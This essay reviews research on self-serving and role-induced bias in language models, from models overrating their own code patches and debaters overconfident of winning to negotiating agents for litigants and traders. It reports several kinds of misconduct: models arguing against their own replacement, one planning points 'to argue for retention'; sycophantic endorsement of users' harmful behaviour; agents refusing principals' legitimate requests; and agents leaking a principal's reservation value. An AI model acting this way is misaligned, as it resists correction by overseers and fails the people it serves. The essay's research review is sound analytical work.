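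The blind spot probably arises because the models had rarely seen an answer change direction halfway through, so they carried on as most answers do. Tsui counted phrases such as "wait" and "hold on" in the examples that developers use to train models. The typical example in most ordinary collections contained none, while the typical example in two collections written by reasoning models contained between 30 and 170. Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer removed 89% of the blind spot on average, which suggests that self-regard has little to do with it, since one word should not have so large an effect on a self-serving bias.

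### Good words for one's own name

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for something like self-love, from 72 experiments on eight models. In the basic task, a model saw two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and wrote one of them after each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the words in their own favour 87% to 98% of the time.

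The preference vanished when the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, where, unlike on the website, the model is not told that it is ChatGPT. Adding one line to tell GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT brought the preference back. When told instead that it was Gemini or Claude, GPT-4o gave that rival nearly all the pleasant words. Models even preferred "Kingo", an invented model, when told that they were Kingo.

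The preference follows whatever identity the conversation gives the model, not the model's weights, since one sentence can transfer it to a competitor. Models may have learned from human text that people speak well of themselves. Lehr and colleagues argue that the models are not merely role-playing, because telling them to be neutral barely reduced the effect. This argument is only moderately convincing, because a model can play the part of ChatGPT and still fail to be neutral when told to be.

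The effect was also much smaller in realistic decisions. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it rated a job candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When told that it was Gemini, it rated them 5.05 and 5.12. Models favoured the option connected with their supposed identity in 20 of 24 such tests, usually by less than a quarter of a point. These experiments tested names and brands, and no model judged its own work. They make it plausible that a label such as "your own" carries a slight positive association, as Chae and colleagues found, but they do little to explain why GPT-5 would miss the faults in its own patch.

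### Commitment or self-interest

In the coding results, the models' bias toward their own patches was strong only when the patch appeared in the conversation as something the model had already written. Commitment explains this better than self-interest does. Psychologists use the term for people's tendency to defend a choice because they have made it, often even when they would gain by admitting a mistake. A model that wanted its patches to succeed should favour them wherever they appeared, or at least whenever someone said they were its own. This pattern is one reason to have code reviewed in a new conversation.

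*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in simple factual questions. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and then answered again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden. The effect disappeared when the researchers presented the first answer as another model's, so the model wasn't just copying whatever answer it could see.

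The same models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. A model protecting its own interests should be especially hard to sway with criticism, so self-interest explains this poorly. The result is easier to explain if models tend both to agree with what they have already written and to give way when someone objects.

Models don't always stay committed to their own choices, though. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic test in which people tend to put more money into a failing project if they chose it themselves. The model invested $10 million in one of two divisions of a company, learned how that division had done, and then split another $20 million between the two. When the division it had chosen did badly, the model gave it $4.65 million on average, compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had chosen the failing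 division.

If models weigh evidence selectively, commitment should affect their judgment of a patch more than it affected their judgment of the division, because a patch can look right and still fail, while the figures in that test made it clear that the division was failing. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed the division for twenty years, and it did put most of its money into the failing division. But the executive also owned stock options tied to the division and had a child's college tuition to pay. The model may have been serving the character's interests, or acting out a stubborn executive, without being committed to anything it had done itself.

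An experiment could separate commitment to an earlier answer from self-interest by promising a coding agent a reward for every real fault it finds in its own patch. An agent that cares about the reward should judge its own patch more harshly than a stranger's. If the agent still overrates the patch when it is shown as the agent's own earlier answer, but rates it accurately when it comes from the user, self-interest can't be the reason.

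## How models judge likely outcomes and fairness when they have a side

A coding agent that overrates its own patch may be defending something it has already written. An agent that represents a litigant has a side before it writes anything, so if its first forecast favors that side, commitment to an earlier answer can't explain why.

### Debaters who both expect to win

The closest counterpart to the litigants' forecasts comes from *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), which staged 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should share a single carbon market. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing round, and neither model saw the other's speech for a round before writing its own. After every speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory, as a measure of its confidence.

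Only one side can win, so the two sides' true chances of winning add up to 100% and average 50%, however lopsided the motion is. The bets averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. Both sides' final bets were above 75% in 61.7% of the debates and above 50% in all 60.

Prasad and Nguyen then had each model debate a copy of itself, and varied what they told it.

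| Opponent, as described to the debater | Average opening bet | Average closing bet |
|---|---|---|
| Another model (the main experiment) | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| An identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| An identical copy that can see the bets | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| A highly skilled debater (really a copy) | 63.9% | 70.6% |
| An identical copy, so the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Some of the models' confidence seems to have come from believing they were the better debater. Their average opening bet was about 9 points lower when they knew they were facing a copy of themselves, which leaves 14 points that a difference in skill can't justify.

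Telling the models the odds completely removed the excess confidence in their opening bets. This hardly tests judgment, because a model can repeat the number it was given, and o3-mini bet exactly 50 in every opening and closing round. The average bet still rose by 7 points during these debates, but about half of that came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which had opened at 36% and 43%. Most of Gemini's increase brought it up to 50%. In a real lawsuit, nobody can tell the two sides the true odds.

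Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied much more than the models', with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the opening bets in the main experiment. Perhaps the students gave more thought to whom they were facing.

Models bet almost the same amount in public as in private. Bluffing is therefore an unlikely explanation, because a model bluffing to intimidate its opponent should have bet more when the opponent could see the bet.

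The bets are an imperfect measure of belief, though. Under the rules that Prasad and Nguyen describe, a winner receives its own bet *b* and its opponent's bet *o*, while a loser forfeits its own. A debater with probability *p* of winning can therefore expect to gain

$$p(b + o) - (1 - p)b = (2p - 1)b + p\,o$$

A debater's expected payoff grows with its bet whenever its chance of winning is above 50%, so a debater who is only 55% sure should bet the full 100. The models mostly bet well below 100, which suggests that they treated the bet as a probability. For debates in which models faced copies of themselves, another model compared the private bets with the reasoning that accompanied them, and judged about 12% of the bets to be higher than the reasoning supported. A rule that rewarded accurate probabilities would still have been a better choice.

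We also don't know who really won each debate. A jury of six AI judges gave 71.7% of the debates to the side opposing the motion, so a model on that side that bet 72 may have been right, in which case its opponent should have bet 28. All six judges agreed in only 38% of the debates, and Prasad and Nguyen sensibly base their argument on the two sides' bets adding up to more than 100.

Two perfectly calibrated debaters could occasionally both be more than 75% sure of winning, because each placed its bet after seeing its own latest speech but not its opponent's, and both speeches might be excellent. The paper's claim that this is mathematically impossible is therefore slightly too strong. But calibrated bets would still average 50% over many debates, and the actual bets averaged 73% at the start and 83% at the end.

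Prasad and Nguyen ran the debates between February and May 2025, with models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini that are now several generations old. Nobody seems to have directly replicated the debates with newer models.

### Favouring a side or giving high numbers

In all of these bets, the model estimates its own chance of winning, so a model that gives a high percentage to almost any question would produce the same result without favouring its side. Prasad and Nguyen consider this possibility. They note that people tend to use words such as "probably" for a chance of about 70%, close to the average opening bet, and that training on human preferences seems to make models give more ratings of 7 out of 10.

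Models also report very high confidence when they have no side. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of identical models discussed difficult maths and knowledge questions. On one set of maths problems, the small model Ministral reported 98.1% confidence on average but answered only 14.4% of the problems correctly. In more than half of the Ministral teams and more than half of the Qwen teams, every member reported the same confidence. Discussion also made reported confidence less informative. On the knowledge questions, Qwen was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when it checked its work alone, but only 1.4 points more confident after a group debate.

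In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect and could change their answers. A model that switched to its opponent's answer often became more confident than before. Loyalty to a side is a poor explanation for this, since the model had just switched sides. The increase in confidence could be partly reasonable, because two models agreeing on an answer is some evidence for it. The researchers had also told the models to be confident, and neither model's confidence ever fell below 60%.

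One more question in each debate would separate the two explanations. Suppose that a model adds *h* points to any chance it has to estimate, out of habit, and another *r* points if the chance is its own side's. Averaged over both sides of many debates, its answers would be

$$\text{own side's chance} = 50 + h + r$$

$$\text{opponent's chance} = 50 + h - r$$

Prasad and Nguyen asked only for the first number, which was 73%, so *h* + *r* is 23 points. This excess over 50% would be all habit if the same models also gave their opponents 73%, and all role bias if they gave them 27%. If they gave them 47%, it would be 10 points of habit and 13 of role bias.

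Either kind of error could prevent a settlement. Suppose each side's agent in an all-or-nothing lawsuit over $100,000 puts its own side's chance of winning at 73%. The plaintiff expects to receive $73,000 and the defendant expects to pay $27,000, so by Shavell's condition they can settle only if doing so saves them more than $46,000 in combined fees. If the error comes from a habit of giving high numbers, an easy correction is to have both agents estimate the plaintiff's chance, because the habit would then raise both forecasts equally.

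In the motorcycle accident case, students on both sides were predicting the same dollar award, so a habit of naming high figures couldn't have produced the gap between their predictions. The debates are therefore good evidence that two opposing models can both be too sure of winning, but much weaker evidence that they interpret the dispute in their own favour, as the students did.

### Forecasting a lawsuit for each side

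No published study seems to have asked a chatbot to forecast the same lawsuit for each side, although people already consult chatbots about their chances in court. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) attributes this to lawyers being expensive and hard to find. The study examines chatbots' answers about a parenting dispute under Czech law, but it looks for bias by gender, not by side.

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) comes closer, since it studies how models summarise legal material for a particular role, such as a defence lawyer. But a lawyer's summary is supposed to pick out what helps the client, so a one-sided summary shows that the model can follow a role. It is weak evidence of what award the model would predict if its client asked in private.

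The missing experiment will need to control the order in which the two sides appear. In *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024), models that predicted judgments from lists of evidence favoured the party whose evidence came last. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), eight of the models acting as judges significantly favoured a party because of its position in the prompt. Swapping the parties also changed individual rulings in ways that a consistent preference for one position could not explain.

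If the plaintiff's and defendant's advisers each read their own client's evidence last, each would probably forecast a better result for its client. An experimenter could easily mistake this order effect for role bias. To avoid this, each adviser should read the file in both orders, which makes four versions of every case.

*Legal Fact Prediction* also found that predictions depended on how many items of evidence each side had. If a model first lists many arguments for its client and few for the opponent, the difference in number alone might therefore move its estimate. Nobody has tested this with arguments that the model wrote itself, but such lopsided listing would resemble the one-sided search that Schwardmann and colleagues found in human debaters.

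### Dividing goods with a share at stake

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models from 2024 a set of puzzles that economists had designed for people. In two of the puzzles, three people each assign a value to each of four indivisible goods, and the model has to find the fairest division, which may leave a good unused. To compare fairness judgments between roles, they made the model sometimes an outsider and sometimes one of the three people.

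The table gives the value received by the second or third person in the division that each model chose most often. The first number comes from the outsider version and the second from the version in which the model played that person. (Changes of one or two points mean nothing, because the values in the two versions of the second puzzle differ slightly.)

| Model | First puzzle, second person | First puzzle, third person | Second puzzle, second person | Second puzzle, third person |
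|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93 → 48 | 20 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 52 → 97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93 → 93 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 97 → 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 → 48 | 43 → 23 | 60 → 40 | 52 → 54 |
| GPT-4o | 48 → 48 | 43 → 52 | 60 → 20 | 52 → 54 |

Having a share at stake raised the model's own payoff in three of the sixteen cases, lowered it in four and made no real difference in the other nine. Hosseini and Khanna conclude that models are sometimes selfish and sometimes self-sacrificing.

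The divisions the models chose make selfish or generous motives less convincing as explanations. In the second puzzle, Gemini played the third person and GPT-4o played the second, and both chose the division with the largest total value, which gives the three people 48, 20 and 97. Gemini looks greedy because it took goods worth 97, and GPT-4o looks generous because it accepted a good worth 20. The same pattern would appear if being a participant merely made both models pay more attention to the total.

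Some of the sacrifices also helped nobody. When Gemini played the second person in the first puzzle, it gave up a good it valued at 45, and the good went unused. Claude's payoff in the second puzzle fell from 60 to 40 for a similar reason. As a participant, it usually gave each person one good and discarded the fourth, whether it played the second person or the third. This looks more like a simpler way of dividing the goods than concern for the others.

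Small changes in wording can have effects at least as large as the effect of having a stake. In the first puzzle, Claude chose its favourite division 77% of the time as an outsider. Listing the three people in a different order reduced that by 73 percentage points. With only two puzzles, it is difficult to separate the effect of having a stake from the effect of a different prompt.

In the original experiment, which Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe published in 2007, people's answers to the second puzzle didn't change significantly when they were among the recipients. This is a little surprising, since the puzzle, like the 1979 question about pay, lets people choose between fairness principles. They can equalise the three payoffs, maximise their total, or make sure that nobody prefers someone else's share. So people don't always pick the principle that suits them, and a model that shows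 no consistent bias here might still show one when it reads 27 pages of testimony.

### Arguing as the old system and as its replacement

Role had much larger effects in a newer experiment. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with a new one. Each model answered both as the system already in use and as the proposed replacement. The models saw the same test scores in both roles, with the new system ahead by up to 5 percentage points on average.

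A company might reasonably keep a slightly weaker system to avoid the trouble of switching, but a neutral adviser should give the same recommendation whether it is the old system or the new one. A model's self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it recommends keeping the old system when it is the old system, and switching when it is the new one. This rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models, including 61% for GPT-5.2 and 78% for Grok 4 Fast.

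These rates need a baseline because a model that flipped a coin each time would score 25%. It would also recommend the *other* system in both roles 25% of the time, so subtracting this second rate from the first cancels the effect of chance. The difference equals the effect of the role on how often the model recommends keeping the old system. Migliarini and colleagues report both rates for a few models.

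| Model | Favours itself in both roles | Favours the other system in both roles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 77.0% | 0.0% | +77 points |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 76.6% | 0.1% | +77 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.8% | 0.9% | +54 points |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 33.2% | 1.0% | +32 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7% | 23.7% | −20 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preservation rate of all the models, but it was biased against itself. In a further test with real products and their published scores, it agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with lower scores. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that counted only self-favouring answers. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the model.

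In a neutral version of the experiment, the model compared the two systems as an outside evaluator. When models played the replacement, their recommendations usually agreed with the neutral ones. When they played the system in use, agreement was weak or worse than chance for the most biased models. Most of the distortion therefore came from models resisting replacement rather than overselling the replacement system.

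The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2 points better, and it shrank as the evidence became clearer. Selective weighing predicts this pattern, and the models' arguments also fit that explanation. When they argued as the old system, they raised the cost and risk of switching, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. When they argued as the new one, they dismissed such costs and called the same small improvement a major advantage.

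But these were recommendations to management and may not match what the model would estimate in private. In one example, the model's reasoning recognises that the new system is better on all four tests, then plans to mention stability and integration costs "to argue for retention". This is closer to deliberate advocacy than to misjudgment, because the model apparently understood the scores and chose its arguments to suit its role.

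Instructions about whose interests to serve also made a large difference. Telling Qwen3-30B Instruct to put the company's interests before its own lowered its self-preservation rate from 77% to 48%, perhaps because the model had otherwise assumed that its job was to argue for itself. Even an instruction to accept replacement left the rate at 32%.

Reasoning for longer reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 70% at its lowest reasoning setting to 38% at its highest. Some models noticed while reasoning that they might be taking a test, so they could have been trying to look impartial. The researchers checked this in two models by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Neither became more biased, which is some evidence that the improvement was real.

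The experiment can't show that the model cares about its own survival, although the name "self-preservation" suggests it does. A model might be just as biased when it represents the maker of the old system and has nothing to lose itself. Testing a model in that role would show whether the threat of replacement matters or whether having any side to argue is enough. The second possibility matters more for an agent in a lawsuit.

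### Siding with the user

An agent may also have a user-serving bias, whatever its role. Most research on this is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users.

Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues compared models' advice about personal conflicts with human responses. The models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than people did, on general requests for advice and on disputes that Reddit users had described (Stanford, 2026). When users described harmful behaviour, such as deceit or breaking the law, the models endorsed it 47% of the time.

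A model that judges users more kindly than strangers on Reddit do may be equally kind to everyone in the story, so testing for a user-serving bias requires also presenting the conflict from the other person's side. Cheng and colleagues also ran this test and found in 2025 that models often endorse whichever side the user presents, so the same model could tell both people in a quarrel that they were right.

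The bias may weaken or reverse when helping the user means harming someone else. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) asked four models to settle bets between a user and a friend on 100 factual questions, such as how many ribs people have. The user was right in half the prompts, so an impartial model should have declared the user the winner half the time. The researchers wrote four versions of each bet, varying who was right and whose answer came last, and ran each version 50 times.

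All four models tended to agree with the user when no one else stood to lose. When agreeing meant that a friend would lose a bet with the user, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large tended to favour the friend instead. The models also preferred whichever answer came last, and they agreed with the user most when the user's answer was last. A user who describes the opponent's case before their own might therefore get a more favourable judgment than one who does the reverse.

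These bets had correct answers that the models could mostly identify, while the outcome of a lawsuit is much less certain. Still, the result suggests that an agreeable model may not always take its user's side against an opponent. If it considers the other party's potential loss, it might underestimate its own client's chances.

### How one agreeable adviser could keep two litigants apart

Now suppose the supplier and the customer in the unpaid invoice dispute consult the same chatbot. A neutral reader would expect an award of $50,000. The chatbot shifts its forecast by $8,000 towards what the user wants to hear, so it tells the supplier to expect $58,000 and the customer to expect $42,000. If settling would save the two sides a combined $10,000 in fees, an unbiased forecast would leave a settlement zone $10,000 wide, but the $16,000 gap between their forecasts leaves none.

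The chatbot's two forecasts look just like those of the plaintiffs and defendants in the accident case, although it has no money at stake and no opinion about who should win. This can happen even if neither conversation mentions the other.

An ordinary comparison of the two sides would mix this shift with any role bias. Let *n* be the neutral forecast, *r* the shift towards the assigned side and *u* the shift towards the person asking:

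$$\text{forecast} = n + r\,s + u\,a$$

Here *s* is +1 if the agent represents the supplier and −1 if it represents the customer, and *a* is +1 if the supplier is asking, −1 if the customer is and 0 if a mediator is. When each party asks its own agent, *s* and *a* are equal and the gap is 2(*r* + *u*). With *r* at $3,000 and *u* at $5,000, the gap is again $16,000. If a mediator questions both agents instead, *a* is 0 and the gap falls to 2*r*, or $6,000.

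If there is no mediator, it might help to ask about "the supplier" and "the customer" without revealing which one is asking, as long as the model can't guess.

Real clients also supply the facts, and they usually leave some out. *DLawBench* (2026) tested models in multi-turn legal consultations and found that they may accept a client's account and then use real legal knowledge to support it, or invent support for a theory that favours the client. The answer can look professional even though nobody has checked the client's account.

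Some of the gap between two litigants' forecasts would come from their advisers hearing different facts, not from bias. But an experienced lawyer knows that clients omit things and asks about what is missing. An adviser that never discounts a one-sided story will be too optimistic for both clients, even if it reasons correctly from what each says.

This could already be affecting the courts, but the evidence is thin. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in American federal courts, suggests that agreeable chatbots may reinforce litigants' overconfidence. It also offers a simpler explanation for weak cases. If chatbots make complaints much easier to write, people may file claims that weren't worth the effort before, even if they are no more optimistic about winning.

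Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* discusses a complaint by the insurer Nippon about a woman who tried to reopen a case she had already settled. Nippon alleges that an AI system gave her legal conclusions about her situation, and that dozens of filings followed in two lawsuits. These are one party's allegations, and they don't show what the same system would have advised Nippon.

Agreeable advice may still bring two people's views closer together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views less polarised on average, though the effect was smaller when the chatbot was more sycophantic. Similarly, a litigant who expects $90,000 might expect $70,000 after talking to an agreeable chatbot, which is still too high but closer to what the other side would pay.

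## What happens when agents negotiate for a principal

In the human experiments, having a side biased people's estimates of the award, the biased estimates made them demand more, and some pairs' demands were then too far apart for a deal. This result would carry over to AI agents only if they went through the same steps. For example, two litigants with over-optimistic advisers can still settle if the agents bargaining for them ignore the forecasts or give way.

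The evidence that a role skews a model's estimate is mixed. Debating models were too sure of winning, but having a share at stake had no consistent effect in the puzzles that Hosseini and Khanna used. In theory, an inflated estimate should lead to a tougher demand. *AI and the law* (2024) gives the example of Quincy, who blames a car dealer for his van's explosion. If the judgment would be $100,000, raising his estimated chance of winning from 50% to 70% should raise the least he will accept by $20,000. But an agent that puts the chance at 70% might still settle midway between its offer and the dealer's.

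### Bargaining over a supply contract

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares how agents behaved in 9,840 negotiations with what economic theory predicts. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell each unit for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both get nothing if they fail.

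The theoretical benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy and each draws sensible conclusions from the other's offers. A buyer expecting high demand has a reason to hide it, because the seller would charge more if it knew. Despite this incentive, the two sides agree after 1.25 rounds on average in equilibrium.

In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained against a copy of themselves.

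| Agents | Reached a deal | Average rounds | Share of possible gains | One side accepted a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models, such as GPT-5.2 | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0% |
| Mid-tier models, such as GPT-5-mini | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Older models, such as GPT-4o-mini | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 0% |

Overall, 98.9% of these negotiations ended in a deal. The worst errors were deals that an agent should have refused. In 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations, one side took a loss, usually because the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Both agents had instructions to reject such terms.

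The extra rounds look more like stubbornness, but much of the delay seems to have come from clumsy offers. Sellers who went first proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand, when they could have offered terms that would reveal which kind of buyer they faced. Each round of delay reduced the value of a deal by between 10% and 60%, depending on how patient each side was told it was. After this reduction, the agents kept 66% of the possible gains, compared with 96% in equilibrium.

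Holding out also seems to have raised profits. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the talks lasted 0.43 rounds longer than when their roles were reversed, and the seller made a profit of $931 instead of $680. An agent that holds out because it overrates its position should usually lose money.

Agents got better terms when they were told they were in a stronger position. In equilibrium, the buyer's share of the gains rises from about 13% when the seller is much more patient to 91% when the buyer is much more patient. Agents acting as buyers got 40% and 71%, a change only about two-fifths as large. If a private forecast of a verdict affects an agent's demands in a similar way, much of a bias in the forecast would not show up in those demands. However, these agents' instructions gave exact patience figures that both sides knew, and an agent may treat its own opinion of a case differently.

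The high rate of agreement is weak evidence against self-serving bias, because the experiment gave the agents little opportunity to show it. Both agents knew the costs and prices, and neither had to interpret conflicting testimony. There was also no judge. A plaintiff who rejects a fair offer may expect the judge to award more, but a seller who rejected every offer in this game was certain to get nothing.

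### Opening prices

A biased seller is likely to ask for too much. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) had six models haggle over an item, each side knowing only its own valuation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller and badly as a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to beat its opponents in both roles, while GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both.

Ríos and colleagues suggest that Gemini values an item more highly when it is selling. That would be close to the human bias, but they inferred this from prices rather than asking the model for a valuation. When Gemini bargained with itself, the seller gained more than the buyer until the difference between their valuations reached about 65. The figure for Claude was about 50.

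A habit of charging certain prices would produce the same pattern. Suppose a seller values an item at 40 and usually gets about 65 for it. She gains 25, while a buyer who would have paid 80 gains 15 and one who would have paid 100 gains 35. The buyer gains more than the seller once the buyer's valuation passes 90, which is 50 above the seller's, although the seller's idea of what the item is worth never changed. The seller also always made the first offer, so any advantage of going first would look like an advantage of selling.

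Opening offers strongly predicted final prices, with correlations of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Ríos and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which the first number mentioned pulls the final one towards it. But part of the correlation may come from how they rescaled both prices, using the two private valuations, which changed from game to game. If every seller opened at 50 and settled at 48, the rescaled prices would still be almost perfectly correlated, even though the opening offers never varied.

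Many sellers opened at 50 in games where the buyer was willing to pay between 60 and 80. They couldn't see the buyer's valuation, but a seller that overestimated its prospects would probably have started higher.

### Agents that reveal their principal's limit

The agents in those two experiments bargained over profits, with no instructions from a client about what to keep secret or when to ask permission. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models negotiate for a simulated principal over refunds, medical bills, rental deposits and similar matters. The benchmark combines 252 situations with seven tactics the other side might use, making 1,764 scenarios. The results come from the 1,435 scenarios that Liu set aside for testing.

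The principal gave the agent an amount it could accept without asking and a reservation value it must never go below, and the agent needed approval for anything in between. A fixed program made the counterparty's offers, so the same moves always received the same response. Liu counted an episode as a faithful success if the agent reached a deal within the limit, or walked away when no such deal existed, without exceeding its authority or revealing secrets.

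Faithful success ranged from 6% to 75% across the models. A program that followed simple rules succeeded in 92% of cases, so the scenarios were not the main obstacle. The agents told the counterparty their principal's reservation value in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. They agreed to terms below that value less often (1% to 26%).

In one episode, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the most successful model, asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed "at or above $145". The provider then settled at $145, the client's exact limit. Liu's counterparty always exploits any limit it learns, so a single sentence like this erased the careful program's whole gain. Real opponents may do less damage, since current models often fail to use a limit they have learned.

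Deals were much rarer here than in the supply-chain experiment. The models reached deals in 29% to 82% of episodes, and the careful program in 82%. So agents sometimes miss available deals, but overconfidence is only one possible reason. When a company falsely said that its offer was final and that nobody else could review the case, agents asked for a higher authority only 56% of the time. One always existed, so an agent that stopped there may have given up too soon. The model with the lowest deal rate, gpt-oss-20b, also often failed to write its replies in the required format.

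Liu tested no frontier models and turned off longer reasoning where possible, so the strongest current agents may do considerably better. A more basic limitation for studying bias is that the principal gave the agent the reservation value. The agent never had to estimate what a court would award, so these scenarios can't show whether it would have overestimated the award.

Li and Shi found a different pattern when they tested 13 models on loyalty problems in June 2026. Nine models harmed their principal in at most 20% of the trials. Three did so in 54% to 75%, mostly by refusing the principal's legitimate requests, such as one to summarise her notes about a car she was selling. These refusals had nothing to do with optimism about the price.

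Li and Shi also describe agents that give in under pressure. In their example, a buyer says he will pay $11,500 or leave, and the seller's agent accepts, although the seller wanted at least $12,000. They trace this to the same training that makes models agree with users. If they are right, an agent may exaggerate a forecast to please its client, then try to please the other side during the talks, when it mostly hears from them.

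### Trading for real people

In Project Deal, the trial in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. Both differences were large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

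The people whose agents got worse prices didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each market, without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

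With only 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 could easily be due to chance, but is also compatible with a moderate ability to spot the better agent. A difference of two or three dollars is hard to notice on a used item with no standard price. A litigant may find a poor settlement even harder to recognise, because she will never learn what the judge would have awarded. People may therefore be unable to correct a biased agent by looking at the deals it makes.

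The employees' instructions about tactics also made little difference. Sellers who asked for tough bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the asking prices they had named beforehand, which were about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling an agent to be aggressive.

Anthropic notes that this is in some tension with a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra. As Liang and Xu describe it, the experiment used the same model throughout and varied who wrote its instructions. Differences between the people carried over into their agents' deals and grew. The two findings may be compatible, because in Project Deal the tone of the instructions hardly mattered but the principal's own price did affect the result.

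A principal's instructions can also bring human bias into the negotiation. If a supplier overrates her claim and tells her agent to accept nothing below $75,000, the agent can turn down a good offer without being biased itself. A test of the agent's own judgment therefore has to let the agent set the limit.

Agents also make mistakes because they know too little about the person they represent. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each gave away a book and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read, then agents traded for them. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with the employees' own rankings on 61% of pairs, versus 50% for random guessing. The agents traded well on what they knew, so the market's shortcomings came mostly from this missing information. When Anthropic reran the markets dozens of times, it again found that the choice of model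 mattered more than the instructions.

### Biased agents that give in

In many of the errors in these studies, agents conceded too much. They revealed their limits, opened with modest prices and accepted contracts that lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar failure in a real shop, where employees talked a modified version of Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The human experiments would lead us to expect the opposite errors, with agents asking for too much, rejecting reasonable offers and ending up in front of the judge.

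An agent can be overoptimistic and still accept a low offer. Suppose a neutral reader values an unpaid invoice at $50,000 and the supplier's agent privately values it at $58,000. The customer offers $40,000, insists that this is final, and the agent accepts. Anyone who saw only the deal would conclude that the agent was too pessimistic or too weak, even though its forecast was too high and had no effect on what it did.

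This kind of bias could start to matter when developers make their agents firmer. An agent that had learned to hold out for its own estimate of the claim would reject the $40,000, but it would also reject $55,000, which is better than the neutral estimate. Making agents less likely to give in could therefore cause impasses that the old agent avoided by giving in.

An increase in failed negotiations doesn't by itself show that a model overrates its client's case, because firmness can also prevent deals. When Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B the loyalty instructions that Li and Shi had developed, it committed fewer breaches, but its deal rate fell from 59% to 26% and its faithful success rate fell by 7 points.

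Agents with different principals can cooperate poorly because they miscommunicate, not only because they take sides. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users shared tasks, such as dividing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Preventing agents from ordering food until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than simply rerunning them, so at least some of the failures came from miscommunication.

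### Running the accident case with agents

Nobody seems to have run the motorcycle accident case with language models on both sides. The closest study is probably *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), in which a model played criminal defendants deciding whether to accept a plea offer. The study examined how the decision depended on guilt and the chance of conviction. But no agent played the prosecutor, so there was no opposing forecast to compare and no negotiation that could fail.

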